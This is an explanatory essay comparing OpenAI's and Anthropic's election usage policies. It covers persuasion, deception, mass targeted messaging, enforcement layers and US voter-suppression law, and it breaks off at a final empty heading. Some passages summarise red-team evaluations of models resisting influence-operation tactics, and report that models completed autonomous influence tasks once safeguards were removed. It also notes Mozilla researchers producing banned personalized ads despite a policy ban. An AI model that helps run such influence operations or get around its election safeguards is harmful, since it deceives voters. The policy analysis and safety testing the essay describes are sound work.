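# How AI Usage Policies Can Separate Political Persuasion from Electoral Deception

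## What an election rule for an AI assistant has to decide

The companies that build AI assistants publish usage policies that set out what customers may do with their models, and enforce them by blocking outputs or restricting accounts. The large developers' policies include provisions on elections. An assistant that writes fluent text for anyone at almost no cost is as useful to someone who wants to keep people from voting as it is to a campaign volunteer. An election rule has to be strict enough to avoid helping with voter suppression, but not so strict that it gets in the way of campaign work and a great deal of ordinary political discussion.

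Three users ask an AI assistant for help. The first wants an op-ed arguing that readers should elect a particular candidate for mayor. The second wants a text message telling voters that the election is on Wednesday, when it is on Tuesday. The third, who works for a campaign, wants 5,000 factually accurate emails, each tailored to one voter using what the campaign knows about them.

All three requests are political, so a rule against "political content" treats the op-ed and the text message with the wrong date alike. A rule against false content works better because it blocks the text message and allows the op-ed. But it doesn't help with the 5,000 emails, the request people disagree about. Even the text message can't be judged entirely by whether it is false, since a volunteer may have copied the date from an old flyer, and a county clerk may want a realistic fake for training poll workers.

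### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and demobilization

*Political persuasion* is an open attempt to change someone's view or vote by argument, appeal or emphasis. "Open" means that readers know someone is trying to win them over, and know who. Persuasion includes one-sided advocacy, such as an op-ed that praises a candidate's housing record and omits the budget overruns. Most op-ed readers expect this one-sidedness.

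*Electoral deception* is knowingly causing false beliefs about how to vote, what a candidate said or did, or who is speaking, in order to affect an election. The Wednesday text message is a clear example. The volunteer with the old flyer didn't knowingly mislead anyone, and the clerk wasn't trying to affect the election, so neither committed electoral deception. The definition also excludes most argument about policy, such as the claim that a tax plan will ruin small businesses, because it isn't about any of the listed subjects. But for the same reason, it excludes lies such as an invented unemployment figure. Whether a rule should cover those lies is much harder to decide than whether it should cover the Wednesday text.

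*Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's judgment, and it doesn't require false statements. Suppose a campaign knows that a voter is terrified of burglary and sends them crime reports every night at midnight before asking for their vote. The reports are all accurate, but they work mainly through the voter's fear, not their judgment. Ordinary campaigning appeals to fear too, and nobody has a clear test for when an appeal stops informing judgment and starts bypassing it. A policy that bans "manipulation" without further guidance leaves that decision to whoever applies it.

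*Demobilization* means getting people not to vote, and it overlaps with the other categories. "Neither candidate has earned your vote, so stay home" is an argument that people have long made openly. Falsely telling voters that the polls closed at noon has the same aim, but it is deception. Policies differ on whether the honest argument counts as a violation.

Several of these terms could apply to the 5,000 emails. If the campaign signs them, they look like persuasion. If the campaign makes each one appear to come from a neighbour, they are deception about who is speaking, even though every word about the candidate is true. If the campaign chose each voter's message to exploit a known weakness, they may be manipulation. These cases differ in who appears as the sender, what data the campaign used and what it used the data for. Much of that never appears in the prompt, so the wording of the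 request could be identical in all of them.

### Four places to draw the line

The people who write an election rule also have to decide where to apply it, since different information is available at different points. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a four-layer arrangement for Claude, the company's assistant.

The usage policy comes first. Because it is only a text, it can't detect violations, but it can cover conduct the developer never observes, such as what a customer does with an email after copying it out of the chat window. Customers can also learn from it beforehand why they could lose their access, and the developer has stated grounds for acting later.

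Another layer is the model's trained behaviour. Anthropic uses what it calls character training, which rewards the model for responses that reflect a chosen set of values and traits, including equal treatment of political viewpoints. It reinforces this with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions included in every conversation on Claude.ai, its consumer app. The model can draw on the current request, earlier requests in the conversation, and whatever users have said about themselves. Unlike the other layers, it can do more than allow or refuse a request. If someone asks for the Wednesday message, a model that knows the date can point out that the election is on Tuesday and write a correct reminder. This helps an honest volunteer without giving a liar anything useful. But if a customer's software requests the 5,000 emails separately, each conversation contains only a request for one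 polite and accurate email, with no indication of the total.

The third layer is automated filters, or classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of a violation. A developer can run them across all its traffic and adjust them without retraining the model. They can catch what the model let through, but a filter typically has only a single exchange or conversation to score and lacks information about the user's purpose. The clerk's training example and the fraudster's text message may be the same sentence, and a filter whose score is based only on that sentence can't distinguish them.

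The last layer is action against accounts. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse, where the evidence can be a pattern across many conversations and accounts. Batista (2026), in *Manipulação política antes das eleições?*, reported on a September 2026 case in which Anthropic said it had taken down a network that used Claude to supply about 70 fake websites, with Brazil among the target audiences. A request for a single article may well have looked like any other request for a news story, but the coordination is easier to see across 70 sites with a common hidden source. Account action can come late, however, and this network had already published 8,913 articles. It is also the bluntest remedy, since a wrongly suspended user loses access to the assistant rather than a single answer.

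Anthropic's own tests give some idea of how much results depend on whether a test uses single prompts or longer conversations. One test used 300 harmful prompts, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests to create campaign content. A model passed by helping with a legitimate request or declining a harmful one. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8%. A second test simulated longer conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway opinion that hides who is behind it. On that test, Opus scored 94% and Sonnet scored 90%.

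The two tests differ in more than length, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of length. It does fit the expectation that a scheme spread over several innocent-looking steps is harder to recognise than a blunt request. The pairing in the first test is a good design because it counts wrongful refusals as well as wrongful help, but it needs prompts that can be sorted in advance into harmful and legitimate. The 5,000 emails would not fit clearly into either category, and a near-perfect score on requests that do is weak evidence about performance on those that don't.

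Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. If models come to need less direction, a single instruction could produce a whole campaign, and a filter that checks outputs one at a time would not assess the campaign as a whole.

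### Election law as a guide

American law does not require the developer to allow everything that is legal, though simply copying the law would be convenient. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies that decline to carry or write something.

The Supreme Court's decision in Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019) shows how far this goes. New York requires cable companies to set aside channels for the public, and New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run the ones in Manhattan. Two producers made a film critical of the nonprofit, which later suspended them from its services, and they sued under the First Amendment. They lost, five votes to four. The majority held that running public-access channels is not a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, so the nonprofit was not a state actor and the First Amendment did not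 bind it. An AI developer is further from being a state actor than that, since no city appointed it and no statute obliges it to take all comers. It may forbid perfectly lawful speech, including every one of the 5,000 emails. (The position changes if officials coerce a company into suppressing speech. Then the government is acting, and the Constitution applies to what it does.)

A developer is therefore free to be stricter than the state, but that does not settle whether it should be. American courts have given several reasons for keeping governments from policing political falsehood, and each is worth examining to see whether it also applies to a private firm.

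The first reason concerns error. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court reasoned that people who argue freely will get things wrong, so a law that punishes every mistake ends up punishing argument. Enforcers also make mistakes. This reason applies almost unchanged to a developer, and in one respect it is stronger. Different juries err in different directions, but a single model used in millions of conversations can repeat the same mistake, such as treating a contested claim as settled, whenever the claim comes up.

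Sullivan also supplies the argument about chilling, which is that critics who fear they could not prove a true statement in court will keep it to themselves. The analogy to an AI assistant is looser, because a user who meets a refusal faces no fine or damages and can write the op-ed unaided or try a competitor. Still, vague rules enforced by suspension can have a milder chilling effect, since a person who depends on an account for work may stay well clear of politics.

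An election rule also has to settle who judges what is true. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), which struck down a law against lying about military medals, the lead opinion warned against letting the government draw up a list of subjects on which it may punish falsehoods. A developer can't punish anyone in that sense, but it has its own interests, because the officials its users criticise may regulate it or buy from it. Its judgments about what is true also get much less public scrutiny than a court's. These concerns apply to claims about a candidate's character or a policy's effects, but not to wrong election dates, because an election office publishes the right ones.

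Together, these reasons favour narrow prohibitions on things someone can check and count against rules that make the model a general judge of political truth. None of them shows that a developer must allow everything the law allows.

### How much of this use there is

How much those reasons matter depends partly on how many people bring politics to an assistant and what they want from it. The best public figures come from two Anthropic posts, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (December 2026). The October post analysed 250,000 conversations, a random sample of US consumer conversations on Claude.ai from September 21 to 27, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026).

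| What the conversations involved | Share of US Claude.ai conversations | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | about 5.75% | September 21–27 |
| Elections or voting | about 0.51% | September 21–27 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% | September 21–27 |
| Breaking Anthropic's election rules | about 0.002% | September 21–27 |
| Politics, broadly defined | about 10% | Election Day |
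| Elections or voting | more than 5% | Election Day |

The 0.002% is a share of the full sample of 250,000 conversations, or about five conversations. It can't be a share of the roughly 1,275 election conversations, because 0.002% of those is a fortieth of one conversation. The 0.01% that requested voting advice comes to about 25 conversations, or some 2% of the election conversations. EconoTimes describes that 0.01% as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, so the true share may well be lower.

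Anthropic's 0.51% also measures something different from a similar figure in the newsletter Free Systems. The newsletter's 2026 analysis, *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, found that politics was the main subject of about half a percent of US Claude conversations in April and May, ranking 66th out of 189 topics. Anthropic's 0.51% covers elections alone, and its 5.75% includes any conversation that touches on politics, policy or social issues.

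The two sources do agree that people more often want information than advice. In the Free Systems analysis, nearly half of political requests ended in an explanation, and only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Anthropic likewise found that most people came for information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. In lower-profile contests, namely judicial races and ballot measures, people were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote. This is not surprising, since voters have the least other information about those contests, but it means a refusal to discuss vote choice would affect them most there.

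The share of conversations about politics nearly doubled between September and Election Day, while the share about elections or voting rose about tenfold, to more than half of the political conversations. A rule that wrongly blocks voting questions therefore does most of its damage in the few days when a correction a week later would come too late to help voters.

The December post says that misuse "remained rare". The September sample had roughly 250 election conversations for every one that broke the rules, which suggests that a clumsy rule would mostly affect people who weren't breaking them. But the count of five violations is uncertain, because chance alone could make it two or twelve in a sample of this size, and it includes only the violations that Anthropic's method recognised. The sample also covers only the consumer app. It leaves out customers who connect their own software to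 the model, which is the more likely route for anyone who wants 5,000 emails. Conversations are also a poor unit for measuring harm. A network with 70 websites could account for a tiny fraction of the traffic and still reach more voters than the number of people who asked Claude how to register.

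## How the main developers draw the line now

During the 2026 US midterms, both OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic prohibited the campaign worker's 5,000 tailored emails. Nine days after Election Day, Anthropic dropped the clause that had ruled them out, while OpenAI kept its ban. Both companies forbid the text message with the wrong date, but they disagree about how much honest persuasion a customer may produce.

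The main developers' rules depend on five features of a request: whether it is political, whether the content is false, whether it hides who is speaking, how many messages it produces, and whether it uses personal data to tailor a message to an individual. A policy can also combine these features, for instance by banning mass messages only when they hide their source.

### OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging

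OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026, deal with elections in one line, which bars customers from using the company's services for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". The line appears in a list of ways to manipulate or deceive people, alongside fraud, spam and impersonation. A copy printed on October 3, 2025 has the same wording, and the latest revision concerned other subjects, such as using OpenAI's outputs to train rival models.

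OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines political campaigning as generating or distributing *scaled campaign messaging*, in text, audio or images, that advocates for or against a candidate, political party or ballot measure. The advocacy can be implied. This definition is much narrower than the phrase alone, which would cover the mayoral op-ed, a stump speech and a slogan for a school board race. The restriction applies to everyone, including a supporter with no connection to a campaign.

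A campaign can still use ChatGPT to prepare staff memos, summarise polling, plan events, analyse budgets and check compliance. It can also get help with speeches, scripts and talking points, and brainstorm slogans, as long as a person will deliver the words.

Under OpenAI's policy, a campaign can't use the model to create or automatically send campaign emails, texts, robocalls, posts or comments as part of scaled messaging. It also can't build a chatbot that talks to voters, or ask the model which voter or donor should receive which message. OpenAI forbids messages written for individuals or segments of the electorate "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". The 5,000 emails therefore break the rule even if every one is true, the campaign signs them all and a staff member reads each before it goes out. The rule makes sense if the worry is the volume of messages and how precisely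 they are targeted, because a reviewer who corrects mistakes reduces neither.

The rule is hard to apply because OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled". OpenAI suggests that campaigns ask themselves whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts scaled messaging or automates its distribution, which doesn't help anyone unsure what "scaled" means. Posts are on the forbidden list, but a supporter who wants one Facebook post is hardly asking for scaled messaging. An op-ed is a single text, but a newspaper may deliver it to 50,000 people. Both are probably allowed, since the definition is about mass production, though a cautious user could reasonably conclude otherwise.

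Translation raises a similar problem. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists translation and "everyday writing" among the permitted uses. A campaign that asks for a Spanish version of a leaflet it will mail to 10,000 homes is both translating and adapting scaled messaging.

The line on data is clearer, though it separates two similar uses. OpenAI allows trend analysis, so a campaign may ask what renters under 30 care about, but it may not ask which people on its list should get a leaflet about rent. Anyone with a spreadsheet can make that selection by hand, so the rule mostly makes it less convenient. The rule is a much greater obstacle when the selection depends on hundreds of details about each person.

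The help page doesn't define two other words in the one-line ban, "lobbying" and "demobilization". Mass messages in favour of a carbon tax that isn't on any ballot fall outside the definition of campaigning, but they may count as lobbying, and so may a tenant's letter to a city councillor. When OpenAI (2024) set out its approach to that year's elections, it barred applications that discourage voting, such as by claiming that a vote is meaningless. That claim is an opinion, so if OpenAI still interprets "demobilization" this way, an honest essay in favour of not voting breaks its rules.

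OpenAI's reasons for banning campaigning and lobbying have changed more than the ban itself. Futurism reported that a version of the policy updated in March 2023 already prohibited both. In January 2024, OpenAI said it was still working out how effective its tools might be at personalized persuasion, and would not let people build campaign or lobbying applications until it knew more. On its help page in 2026, OpenAI says the limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. In its 2026 election post, it adds that norms for using AI in politics are still developing.

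The 2024 reason raised a question that experiments could answer, and researchers have now run many experiments on AI persuasion. The 2026 reason is harder to test because OpenAI doesn't describe what a society that has adapted would look like. It also doesn't give a date for reviewing the ban, which has now lasted through a presidential election and a midterm. However, its related refusal to run political ads on its platform is limited to "this cycle".

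After the January 2024 announcement, researchers at the Mozilla Foundation tested the ban with an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription. In about five minutes they generated US election campaign ads personalized for several types of voter, and they concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing its policy. This was one quick experiment on a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT behaves today. But it does show that a model may produce content that its developer's policy bans.

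### Anthropic's three versions

Anthropic started out stricter than OpenAI is now. Its *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) described a ban on political campaigning and lobbying, which the company said was a precaution because generative AI was new. A few months later, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective June 6 of that year, spelled out the ban. It prohibited using Claude to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" or to lobby, including by communicating directly with officials to influence legislation.

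A single message could break this rule, even if it was true. The mayoral op-ed clearly broke it. Read literally, the rule also banned a student's essay in favour of rent control, because the essay takes a position on an issue. The tenant's letter to the councillor broke it too. Anthropic kept the ban through the presidential election, and its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) restated it a month before the vote: no promoting a candidate, party or issue, no targeted political campaigns, and no soliciting votes or donations.

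The company abandoned this approach the following year. In *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic wrote that users had told it the blanket ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It still considered the risks to democratic processes prominent, but from September 15, 2025 it restricted only uses that were deceptive, disrupted those processes or involved targeting voters. The new policy allowed the op-ed, the essay and the letter, but not the 5,000 emails, because it still prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" (quoted in Rijo, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, 2026).

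Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on November 12, omits the targeting ban. Anthropic announced the new version in October but applied it only after the midterms, so the ban covered the whole campaign. The older policy was also in force during the September week from which Anthropic drew its sample of conversations, so the handful of violations in that sample were judged against the older text.

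Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents the revised elections section as a further refinement of political restrictions that the company has adjusted in every version. Removing the targeting clause is consistent with the company's 2025 reasoning. If the aim is to prohibit deception and leave honest politics alone, a ban on personal targeting is hard to justify, since a campaign can write to one voter about bus fares and another about schools without misleading either. But in 2025 Anthropic also objected to targeting as "invasive", an objection that applies even when the messages are honest.

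The larger addition is a section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic explained that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The policy already banned this, but the restrictions were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section applies whether the purpose is political or commercial.

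Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to invent people, accounts or outlets to mislead an audience about where a message comes from or how many people agree with it. Customers also may not conceal who sponsors a message meant to sway public opinion or officials, or plant material on sites made to look unconnected so that search engines and AI systems treat it as independent confirmation. The policy also bans building tools for any of this or selling it as a service. The ban on selling matters for enforcement because the firm that runs a fake network often works for someone else and may have no political aim of its own.

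This section does not prohibit open lobbying. A company can write to a councillor under its own name, but it breaks the rule if it hides behind an invented residents' group.

### What remains of the limits on volume and targeting

Anthropic dropped the targeting clause but still prohibits automated calls or messages to voters "at scale that conceal their artificial origin", so some versions of the 5,000 emails would still break its rules. It is unclear what counts as concealing. A campaign that has Claude write each email and signs it with the candidate's name has told voters who is speaking, but not that software chose the words. Candidates have long signed letters that their staff wrote, which suggests that a missing AI label isn't concealment. But the clause specifically mentions artificial origin, and a voter who receives a warm note about her own street may well assume that a person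 wrote it. A campaign that wants to be safe would state in each email that AI wrote it.

Anthropic also prohibits misusing private information, violating privacy law, and using manipulative techniques that distort behaviour by impairing people's decision-making. The campaign with the midnight crime reports could break the rule on manipulation, but the policy gives no test for deciding whether it does. The policy forbids compiling personal data from several sources into profiles for third parties only when doing so furthers another prohibited use. Now that the targeting clause is gone, building a voter profile for an honest campaign no longer automatically meets that condition.

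Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies differ on demobilization. Anthropic forbids discouraging political participation "through deception or intimidation", so it allows an honest argument for abstaining. OpenAI's ban on demobilization has no such qualification.

### The breadth of Anthropic's rule on falsity

Anthropic's policy is stricter about content than its history might suggest. It forbids generating or spreading "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", about subjects that include candidates, parties and policies as well as voting procedures and election security. The rule covers much more than electoral deception, and the invented unemployment figure clearly breaks it.

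The clause might also cover a good deal of ordinary advocacy. It doesn't require the user to know the information is false, so on its face the volunteer who copied the wrong date from an old flyer breaks it along with the fraudster. "Misleading" is also much looser than "false". The op-ed that leaves out the budget overruns contains no untrue sentence, yet the candidate's opponent would certainly call it misleading. Anthropic evidently doesn't read the clause this way, since it counts creating campaign content as a legitimate request in its own tests, but the text leaves room for others to read it that way.

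The county clerk who wants a realistic fake to train poll workers has a similar difficulty, because Anthropic's elections section has no exception for training or research. Anthropic does exempt clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction from its ban on impersonation. It also states in its section on computer networks that the rules do not prohibit authorised security research, and the clerk's purpose is much the same as a security tester's.

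These gaps matter more because Anthropic has changed how it describes enforcement. The 2025 policy let the company restrict an account if it learned of a violation, while the new one, as Rijo points out, lets it act if it suspects one, though it also adds warnings and limits on use as milder responses. Acting on suspicion makes sense against a network of fake accounts, where proof can come only after the articles are published. But combined with a rule against misleading claims about policies, it gives Anthropic a lot of discretion over people whose work is political argument. Anthropic does tell customers that a blocked output doesn't by itself indicate a violation, which should reassure those whose requests a filter blocks by mistake.

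### The rules compared

The table shows what triggers a violation in OpenAI's current policy and in each version of Anthropic's.

| Policy and effective date | Political content as such | Falsity | Hidden identity | Volume | Personal targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 20, 2026 | Lobbying; campaigning only when scaled | Deceit and election interference | Impersonation, fake endorsements, astroturfing | Yes, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure | Yes, even with human review |
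| Anthropic, June 6, 2024 | Yes: any candidate, party, issue or position | Yes, including voting rules and candidates | Yes | One message was enough | Yes, as a form of campaigning |
| Anthropic, September 15, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | Yes |
| Anthropic, November 12, 2026 | No | Yes, including candidates, parties and policies | Yes, with a section of its own | Only if messages conceal their artificial origin | Not by itself |

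Astroturfing, listed in OpenAI's row, means faking independent public support for a view. Both companies ban it, and their current rules agree most closely in treating hidden identity as a violation. A campaign that makes its 5,000 emails appear to come from neighbours violates both policies.

### Models that anyone can download

All of these rules depend on the developer controlling customers' access to the model. Anthropic's policy applies to customers who use Claude through a cloud provider, and in 2024 Anthropic described working with Amazon and Google to detect election abuse on their platforms. Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately.

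A licence for such a model can contain the same prohibitions as a usage policy. Some licences do restrict uses, but standard permissive ones such as MIT and Apache 2.0 do not. The developer of a downloaded model doesn't see prompts, so it can't filter outputs or count emails, and it has no account to suspend. A skilled user can often train out the model's refusals. The developer's remaining remedy is to sue for breach of the licence, which requires knowing who the user is and showing which model they used.

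That threat may well deter established companies and registered campaigns, which have lawyers and reputations to protect, but it will do little to deter an anonymous network abroad. The triggers also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. Researchers can sometimes expose a fake news site from what it publishes, but nobody outside a campaign can easily tell that it used a downloaded model to decide which voter should get which letter. A licence that bans personal targeting therefore depends almost entirely on the user's good faith. A developer that also offers the model through its own website can enforce a full usage policy there, as can any company that hosts the model for others.

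### The case for a broad ban and the case for a narrow one

OpenAI's argument for waiting makes sense for a developer that doesn't know how powerful mass personalized persuasion is. A ban will have made campaigns do some unnecessary work if the technology turns out to be weak, but nobody can rerun elections that it changed. The argument weakens as evidence comes in. It also assumes that the ban keeps the technology out of campaigns, although a campaign that OpenAI turns away can now go to Anthropic or download a model.

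A ban on volume also means the developer doesn't have to judge whether political claims are true. OpenAI can stop 5,000 emails each from the left and the right without deciding whether either side's claims about taxes are fair.

Some broad bans are harder to apply than their supporters often suggest. Anthropic's rule of June 2024 was easy for the model to follow, because a request to promote a candidate is usually obvious from the prompt. OpenAI's current rule is harder to follow, because the model may see only one email at a time. Systems that monitor whole accounts can count similar messages, but they need a threshold, and OpenAI has not published one.

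One argument for a narrow rule is that the 2024 ban blocked an enormous amount of speech that deceived nobody, and Anthropic changed course after hearing from the people affected. Another is that "political" has no clear boundary. Vaccination, rents and a new pedestrian crossing can all be political issues, so whoever enforces a ban on political advocacy has to decide which requests count as politics. Under a rule against fake identities, they instead have to establish a fact, such as whether the neighbour who supposedly signed a letter wrote it or agreed to it. The prompt often doesn't contain the answer, but an investigator can look for it.

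Anthropic's current policy gets only part of the benefit of the narrower approach. Its rules on hidden identity are specific and describe conduct that few people would defend, but its rule on misleading political information brings back the discretion that the narrower approach was supposed to remove. OpenAI's policy is riskier for an honest campaign with a mailing list, while Anthropic's is riskier for a columnist who uses a disputed statistic. This is because OpenAI's policy uses the word "deceit", which implies an intention to mislead.

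## Lies about when, where and how to vote

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about the 5,000 campaign emails, but both forbid the text message that falsely gives Wednesday as the election date, and hardly anyone would want them to allow it. A public office publishes the date, so enforcers can look it up and reach the same answer whatever their politics. The harm is also unusually final, because a voter who turns up on Wednesday has lost their vote, and no correction or fine will give it back. Someone who hears a lie about a candidate can still vote, and may hear the rebuttal too.

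The rule also suppresses no viewpoint, because a person who can't send the false text can still say anything they believe about the candidates, the parties or the voting system. (Australian law draws a similar line between misleading people about how to cast a vote and misleading them about whom to vote for.) Bans on other political lies lack most of these advantages. Even this ban loses some of them when the claim is about who may vote, because people sometimes disagree in good faith about eligibility law.

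The US Supreme Court has left room for a ban on lies about when, where and how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), Chief Justice Roberts wrote for seven justices who struck down Minnesota's ban on political clothing in polling places. But a footnote to the opinion accepts that a state "may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". The Anoka County Attorney later quoted that footnote in a *Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2023) against the same group that had won the clothing case. The footnote is weaker support than it sounds, because nobody in *Mansky* had lied about voting and the justices didn't have to decide what a valid ban would look like.

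### What American law prohibits

Congress did not write any of the three federal statutes below specifically for false voting information. The state laws address it more directly, though Michigan's does so only because the state's supreme court interpreted an older statute to cover it.

| Law | What it prohibits | Mental state |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 241 (criminal) | Two or more people conspiring to injure, oppress, threaten or intimidate someone in the exercise of a federal right, such as voting | Knowingly joining the agreement and sharing its unlawful aim |
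| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) | Intimidating, threatening or coercing someone for voting or trying to vote, or attempting to do so | None stated |
| Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871 (civil) | Conspiring to use force, intimidation or threats to stop a lawful voter from supporting a candidate for federal office | A shared purpose of doing so |
| Minnesota, section 211B.075 | Spreading materially false information within 60 days of an election, including about eligibility | Knowing it is false and intending to impede or prevent someone from voting |
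| Michigan, section 168.932(a), as narrowed in 2024 | False speech about voting requirements or procedures | Intentional falsehood, in an attempt to deter or influence a vote |
| Virginia, section 24.2-1005.1 | Giving a registered voter false information about matters such as the date, time and place of the election or their registration status | Knowing it is false and intending to impede the voter |

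The federal statutes are a poor fit for the Wednesday text. Section 241 doesn't apply to someone who acts alone. The other two require intimidation, threats or something close to them, and a friendly reminder with the wrong date is not intimidating in any ordinary sense. A violation of Section 11(b) is easier to prove in one respect because its text doesn't mention knowledge or purpose, although an attempt to intimidate presumably involves some purpose.

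The state laws fit much better. Virginia's is the narrowest because it doesn't cover voting qualifications, which proved to be the weak point of Minnesota's law.

### The "vote by text" memes

Douglass Mackey ran a popular pro-Trump Twitter account under a pseudonym. Days before the 2016 presidential election, he posted two images, one in English and one in Spanish, telling Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by texting "Hillary" to a five-digit number. He also reposted a third. Prosecutors charged him under section 241 more than four years later. The jurors at first told the judge they could not agree, but they convicted him in March 2023, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

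In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed Mackey's conviction and ordered an acquittal. Both sides accepted that a person who posted the images independently would not violate section 241, so prosecutors had to prove that Mackey knowingly joined an agreement. They argued that he had read the plan in a private Twitter group called the War Room. The group received more than 600 messages a day, and only 12, posted in two short bursts, concerned the scheme. Mackey had posted nothing there for two weeks. He had taken his first two images from 4chan, a public message board where similar images were already circulating. His versions also lacked a line the group had discussed, which explained that only Clinton supporters could vote this way. The judges concluded that no reasonable jury could infer an agreement from this evidence.

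The decision does not make such lies legal. The judges found insufficient evidence of an agreement, so they did not need to decide whether the First Amendment protects the images. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that section 241 covers a scheme to deceive voters and that prosecutors had brought the case in the right district.

Harm was also hard to prove, and prosecutors offered no evidence that Mackey's posts had stopped anyone from voting. About 5,000 people texted the number, but some 98% of them received an automatic reply saying the advertisement was not connected with the Clinton campaign. The campaign had spotted similar images and alerted its text-messaging supplier before Mackey posted his.

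A usage policy that required proof that someone lost their vote would therefore miss cases like this one. A policy that required accomplices, as section 241 does, would also miss them, since a person with an AI assistant can draft, translate and refine such images alone.

### The robocalls about voting by mail

In 2020 Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl arranged a robocall that aimed to suppress the vote of mostly Black voters in Detroit, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025). The call warned that police, debt collectors and government vaccine officials could pursue people who voted by mail (Associated Press, 2025). It attached invented penalties to a lawful way of voting but gave no wrong date or polling place.

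The threat of those penalties brought the call under the federal intimidation statutes. In *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl*, a civil suit in New York, a federal judge ordered the two men to make corrective calls in 2020 and ruled in 2023 that they had violated section 11(b) and the Ku Klux Klan Act. According to Michigan Public (2025), they later agreed to a New York settlement of more than $1 million, and an Ohio judge ordered them to spend 500 hours registering people to vote.

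Michigan's criminal case, *People v. Burkman*, took longer, partly because the state's statute is so general. The statute prohibits using "bribery, menace, or other corrupt means or device" to influence or deter a voter. The Michigan Court of Appeals ruled in 2022 that the call could count as menace. In 2024 the Michigan Supreme Court relied on "other corrupt means or device" instead. Read literally, that phrase could cover almost any underhanded campaign tactic. As the Michigan Attorney General (2024) summarised the ruling, the phrase covers intentionally false speech about voting requirements or procedures when the speaker is trying to deter or influence a vote.

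The defendants argued that they had discouraged only one method of voting, and that there was no evidence they knew the warnings were false. The first argument is weak, since a voter who gives up a mail ballot during a pandemic may well avoid a crowded polling place too. The second is harder to dismiss. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024) lists knowledge of falsity among the issues the Court of Appeals considered when the case returned to it. The court let the charges stand, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. Burkman and Wohl pleaded no contest to four felonies in August 2025, accepting punishment without admitting guilt, so no jury decided whether they knew the warnings were false. A judge sentenced them that December to a year of probation.

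### The fake Biden call

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had made the call with AI. It told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and warned that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans.

The call gave the correct date but misled people about procedure, because "save your vote" suggests that voting in the primary uses up a person's vote. The League of Women Voters, a civic group that encourages people to register and vote, spent money explaining that a primary vote would not affect anyone's vote in November. A filter that compared the dates in a message with an official calendar would have missed this script.

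The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million after finding that he had caused nearly 10,000 calls to go out with false caller ID, intending to defraud voters. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The League and three voters also sued him. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed awarding each voter $7,500, which was the $2,500 in damages set by statute, tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. The court entered judgment against him in November 2025. He told Insurance Journal (2025) that he would not pay the voters, and he has also refused to pay the FCC.

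The voters could win after an acquittal because civil claims require less proof and theirs rested on different statutes. They also didn't have to show that the call had worked, because section 11(b) covers attempts. All three had recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway.

The judgment is still a weak precedent. Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge took the allegations as true. The magistrate judge who wrote the recommendation also assumed, without deciding, that private parties can sue under section 11(b), which courts disagree about. Two companies that helped send the calls responded to the suit and accepted a *Consent Judgment* (2025). According to the League of Women Voters, they acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

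The Mackey, Michigan and New Hampshire prosecutions produced no jury conviction that still stands. In the Michigan case, sentencing came five years after the calls. A developer that waited for a court to decide what counts as voter suppression would not act until several elections had passed.

### When the voting rule itself is in dispute

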